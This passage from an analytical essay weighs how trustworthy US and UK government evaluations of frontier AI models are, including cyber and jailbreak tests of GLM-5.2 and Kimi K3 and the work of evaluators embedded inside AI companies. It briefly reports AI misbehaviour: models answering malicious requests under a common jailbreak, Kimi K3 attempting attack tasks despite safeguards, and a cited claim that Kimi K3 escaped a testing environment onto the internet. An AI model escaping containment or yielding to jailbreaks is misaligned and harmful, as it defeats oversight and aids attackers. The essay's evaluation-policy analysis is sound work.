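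The July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that the testers were trying to be fair. For the mathematics tests, NIST used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model. The centre rated the model's cyber skills level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. UK AISI gave it the same rating on short tasks and a slightly lower one on simulated networks, so the American body was no harsher on this model than the British one. Two private security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 higher, on a par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But they tested how well it investigated and found flaws, whereas the centre mainly tested how well it built attacks.

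Based on this record, readers can trust the centre's individual measurements of Chinese models more than its summary of the AI race. The Commerce Secretary's account of those measurements and that summary is less reliable than either.

### American models as yardsticks

The centre's reports contain findings about American models, which serve as the standard of comparison. In the first DeepSeek report, American models answered 8 per cent of openly malicious requests, or about one in twelve, when a common jailbreak was used. That result would embarrass a company if it were named, but the centre gave one figure for the whole group.

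A comparison of this kind can show that an American model is safer than a Chinese one without showing that the American model is safe. For example, NIST reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. A hospital still could not tell from that result whether the American models' refusals were good enough.

In the worked example, the centre's silence about American models is close to the last row because it applies to both flattering and unflattering results. Buyers should therefore read it as neither a warning nor an endorsement. If the centre published a glowing report on one American model, readers would start to wonder whether its silence about the others meant they had done badly. The reported order to stop publishing leaves readers unsure which rule applies.

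The American centre is most willing to publish the findings that outsiders can check most easily. A sceptic can download DeepSeek's model and repeat at least the public tests. Testing a closed American model with its safeguards switched off requires a version that only the developer can supply, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. Trust in the institution matters most for reports on such tests, which the centre does not issue.

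### Kimi K3 and the value of a second government

The US centre and the UK institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and before anyone could download it. The two bodies could run only a few cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One was ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws that the centre had also used to test GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

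Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which shows that it can succeed but is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network also had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. NIST published these limits alongside the results and called the assessment preliminary. Lutnick again presented the findings as proof that America leads.

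A British signature adds some credibility because Britain has less to gain from an American lead, and an American official who wanted to change a result would have to persuade British scientists to agree. In the worked example, a partner who refuses to rewrite findings lowers the chance of danger after a clean report from 14 per cent back towards 5 per cent.

A joint test cannot further lower the chance that a passing model is dangerous, because both governments share the test's mistakes. Two separate tests with unrelated errors would do better. Only 0.8 of the 20 dangerous models would pass both, along with 64.8 of the 80 safe ones, so a model that passed both would have a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. The separate British and American results on GLM-5.2 come closer to independent testing than the joint work on Kimi K3, but the two bodies share software and talk constantly, so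 their errors are unlikely to be wholly unrelated.

Both governments were also judging a Chinese company. British officials had no obvious reason to resist an unflattering result, but they might have had a reason if the model had come from a firm considering a data centre in Britain. The joint tests of an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model in late 2024 were a harder test of independence. The two bodies have not published another joint report on a named American model since.

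### Companies, buyers and other governments

AI companies are the first to use institute findings, because testers can report a flaw while there is still time to fix it. The public mostly hears about this from the companies' system cards, and a developer has much more reason to mention a flaw it fixed than one it could not. Companies also pass on findings that help their case. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, led his July newsletter, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), with the British institute's finding that open models were catching up in cyber skills. He quoted the institute accurately, and anyone could check the quotation against the published original. But when Anthropic described the US centre's opinion of its safeguards in the summer of 2026, there was no published report to compare it with.

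Government buyers may be able to use results that the public never sees. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support testing when agencies procure AI through a shared platform called USAi (NIST lists it among the centre's recent work). Agencies have a reason to want honest results, even if the Commerce Department would like to promote American products, because they have to deal with the consequences of buying a model that leaks data. A company that refuses a test may also lose a sale, so procurement gives testers some of the leverage that voluntary agreements lack.

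Politicians of both parties treat the centre's findings on Chinese models as reliable. Budd cited the DeepSeek reports, and Khanna quoted the joint finding about Kimi K3's safeguards when he asked the Commerce Department what it planned to do about them. By then, according to the letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, the model had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. These citations are decent evidence that the centre's work is useful, but they only weakly suggest it is unbiased, since both men already wanted tougher treatment of Chinese AI.

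A slanted report could harm other governments most. Many have no laboratory of their own, and Japan planned from the start to draw on other institutes' evaluations. A ministry in Jakarta or Brasília choosing between an American and a Chinese model will notice that the centre's duties include arguing for American technology abroad. It can discount the centre's conclusions, pay for its own tests of the Chinese model or look for a British result. Shared methods would also help, because a foreign official can compare a report with an agreed method without trusting the department that issued it. An international network of institutes has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluation.

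UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of tests and is meant for governments, industry and the public. Such trends are useful for planning, and no single company has much reason to object to them, but they are less useful to someone who has to decide about one model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave private evaluators a kind of access they had not given before. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. The company may insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other outside evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

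OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay of a few weeks matters little for a study of long-term trends, but it could make a warning about a model due out within days too late to affect the release.

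Redactions can also do damage, even when a company has a good reason for them, such as keeping rivals from learning how it trains its models. If an evaluator's conclusion rests on the removed evidence, readers can't check it, and they are in roughly the same position as readers of a government report based on secret tests. They have to rely on the evaluator's reputation and on its willingness to say so if the company ever removed something for a worse reason.

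On paper, these evaluators have a firmer right to publish than the US centre and can see internal data that public-sector testers generally cannot. Ministers also have no power to stop METR from publishing.

METR's staff have less authority than the examiners stationed inside large banks, to whom Anthropic compared them. A bank examiner works for a regulator with a legal right to be there, and the bank cannot end the visit. For now, an AI company chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew their access. Licensing private evaluators, as some have proposed, would give them some of the examiners' authority. There are also few evaluators, and METR works inside both companies, so a blind spot at METR could affect what the public knows about both.

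Private evaluators cannot easily replace a public institute. They lack the classified knowledge needed to judge some advice on weapons, and a company can avoid their scrutiny by not inviting them. They also have no obligation to a foreign ministry or a hospital. They do add a second opinion with a different weakness, since METR might go easy on a company to keep its desk there and an institute might do so to please a minister. Those pressures will sometimes favour the same conclusion, but METR and an institute are less likely to make the same mistake than two teams working for one government. Agreement between them would put a reader closer to the 1.2 per cent than to the 5.

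An institute could also make the private reports more credible by reading the parts that the public cannot. A cleared official could compare METR's full report with the published version and state whether the redactions changed the conclusion. This would take a few days and would not require publishing any secrets, but it would persuade outsiders only if they believed the official was free to say that the redactions had changed the conclusion.
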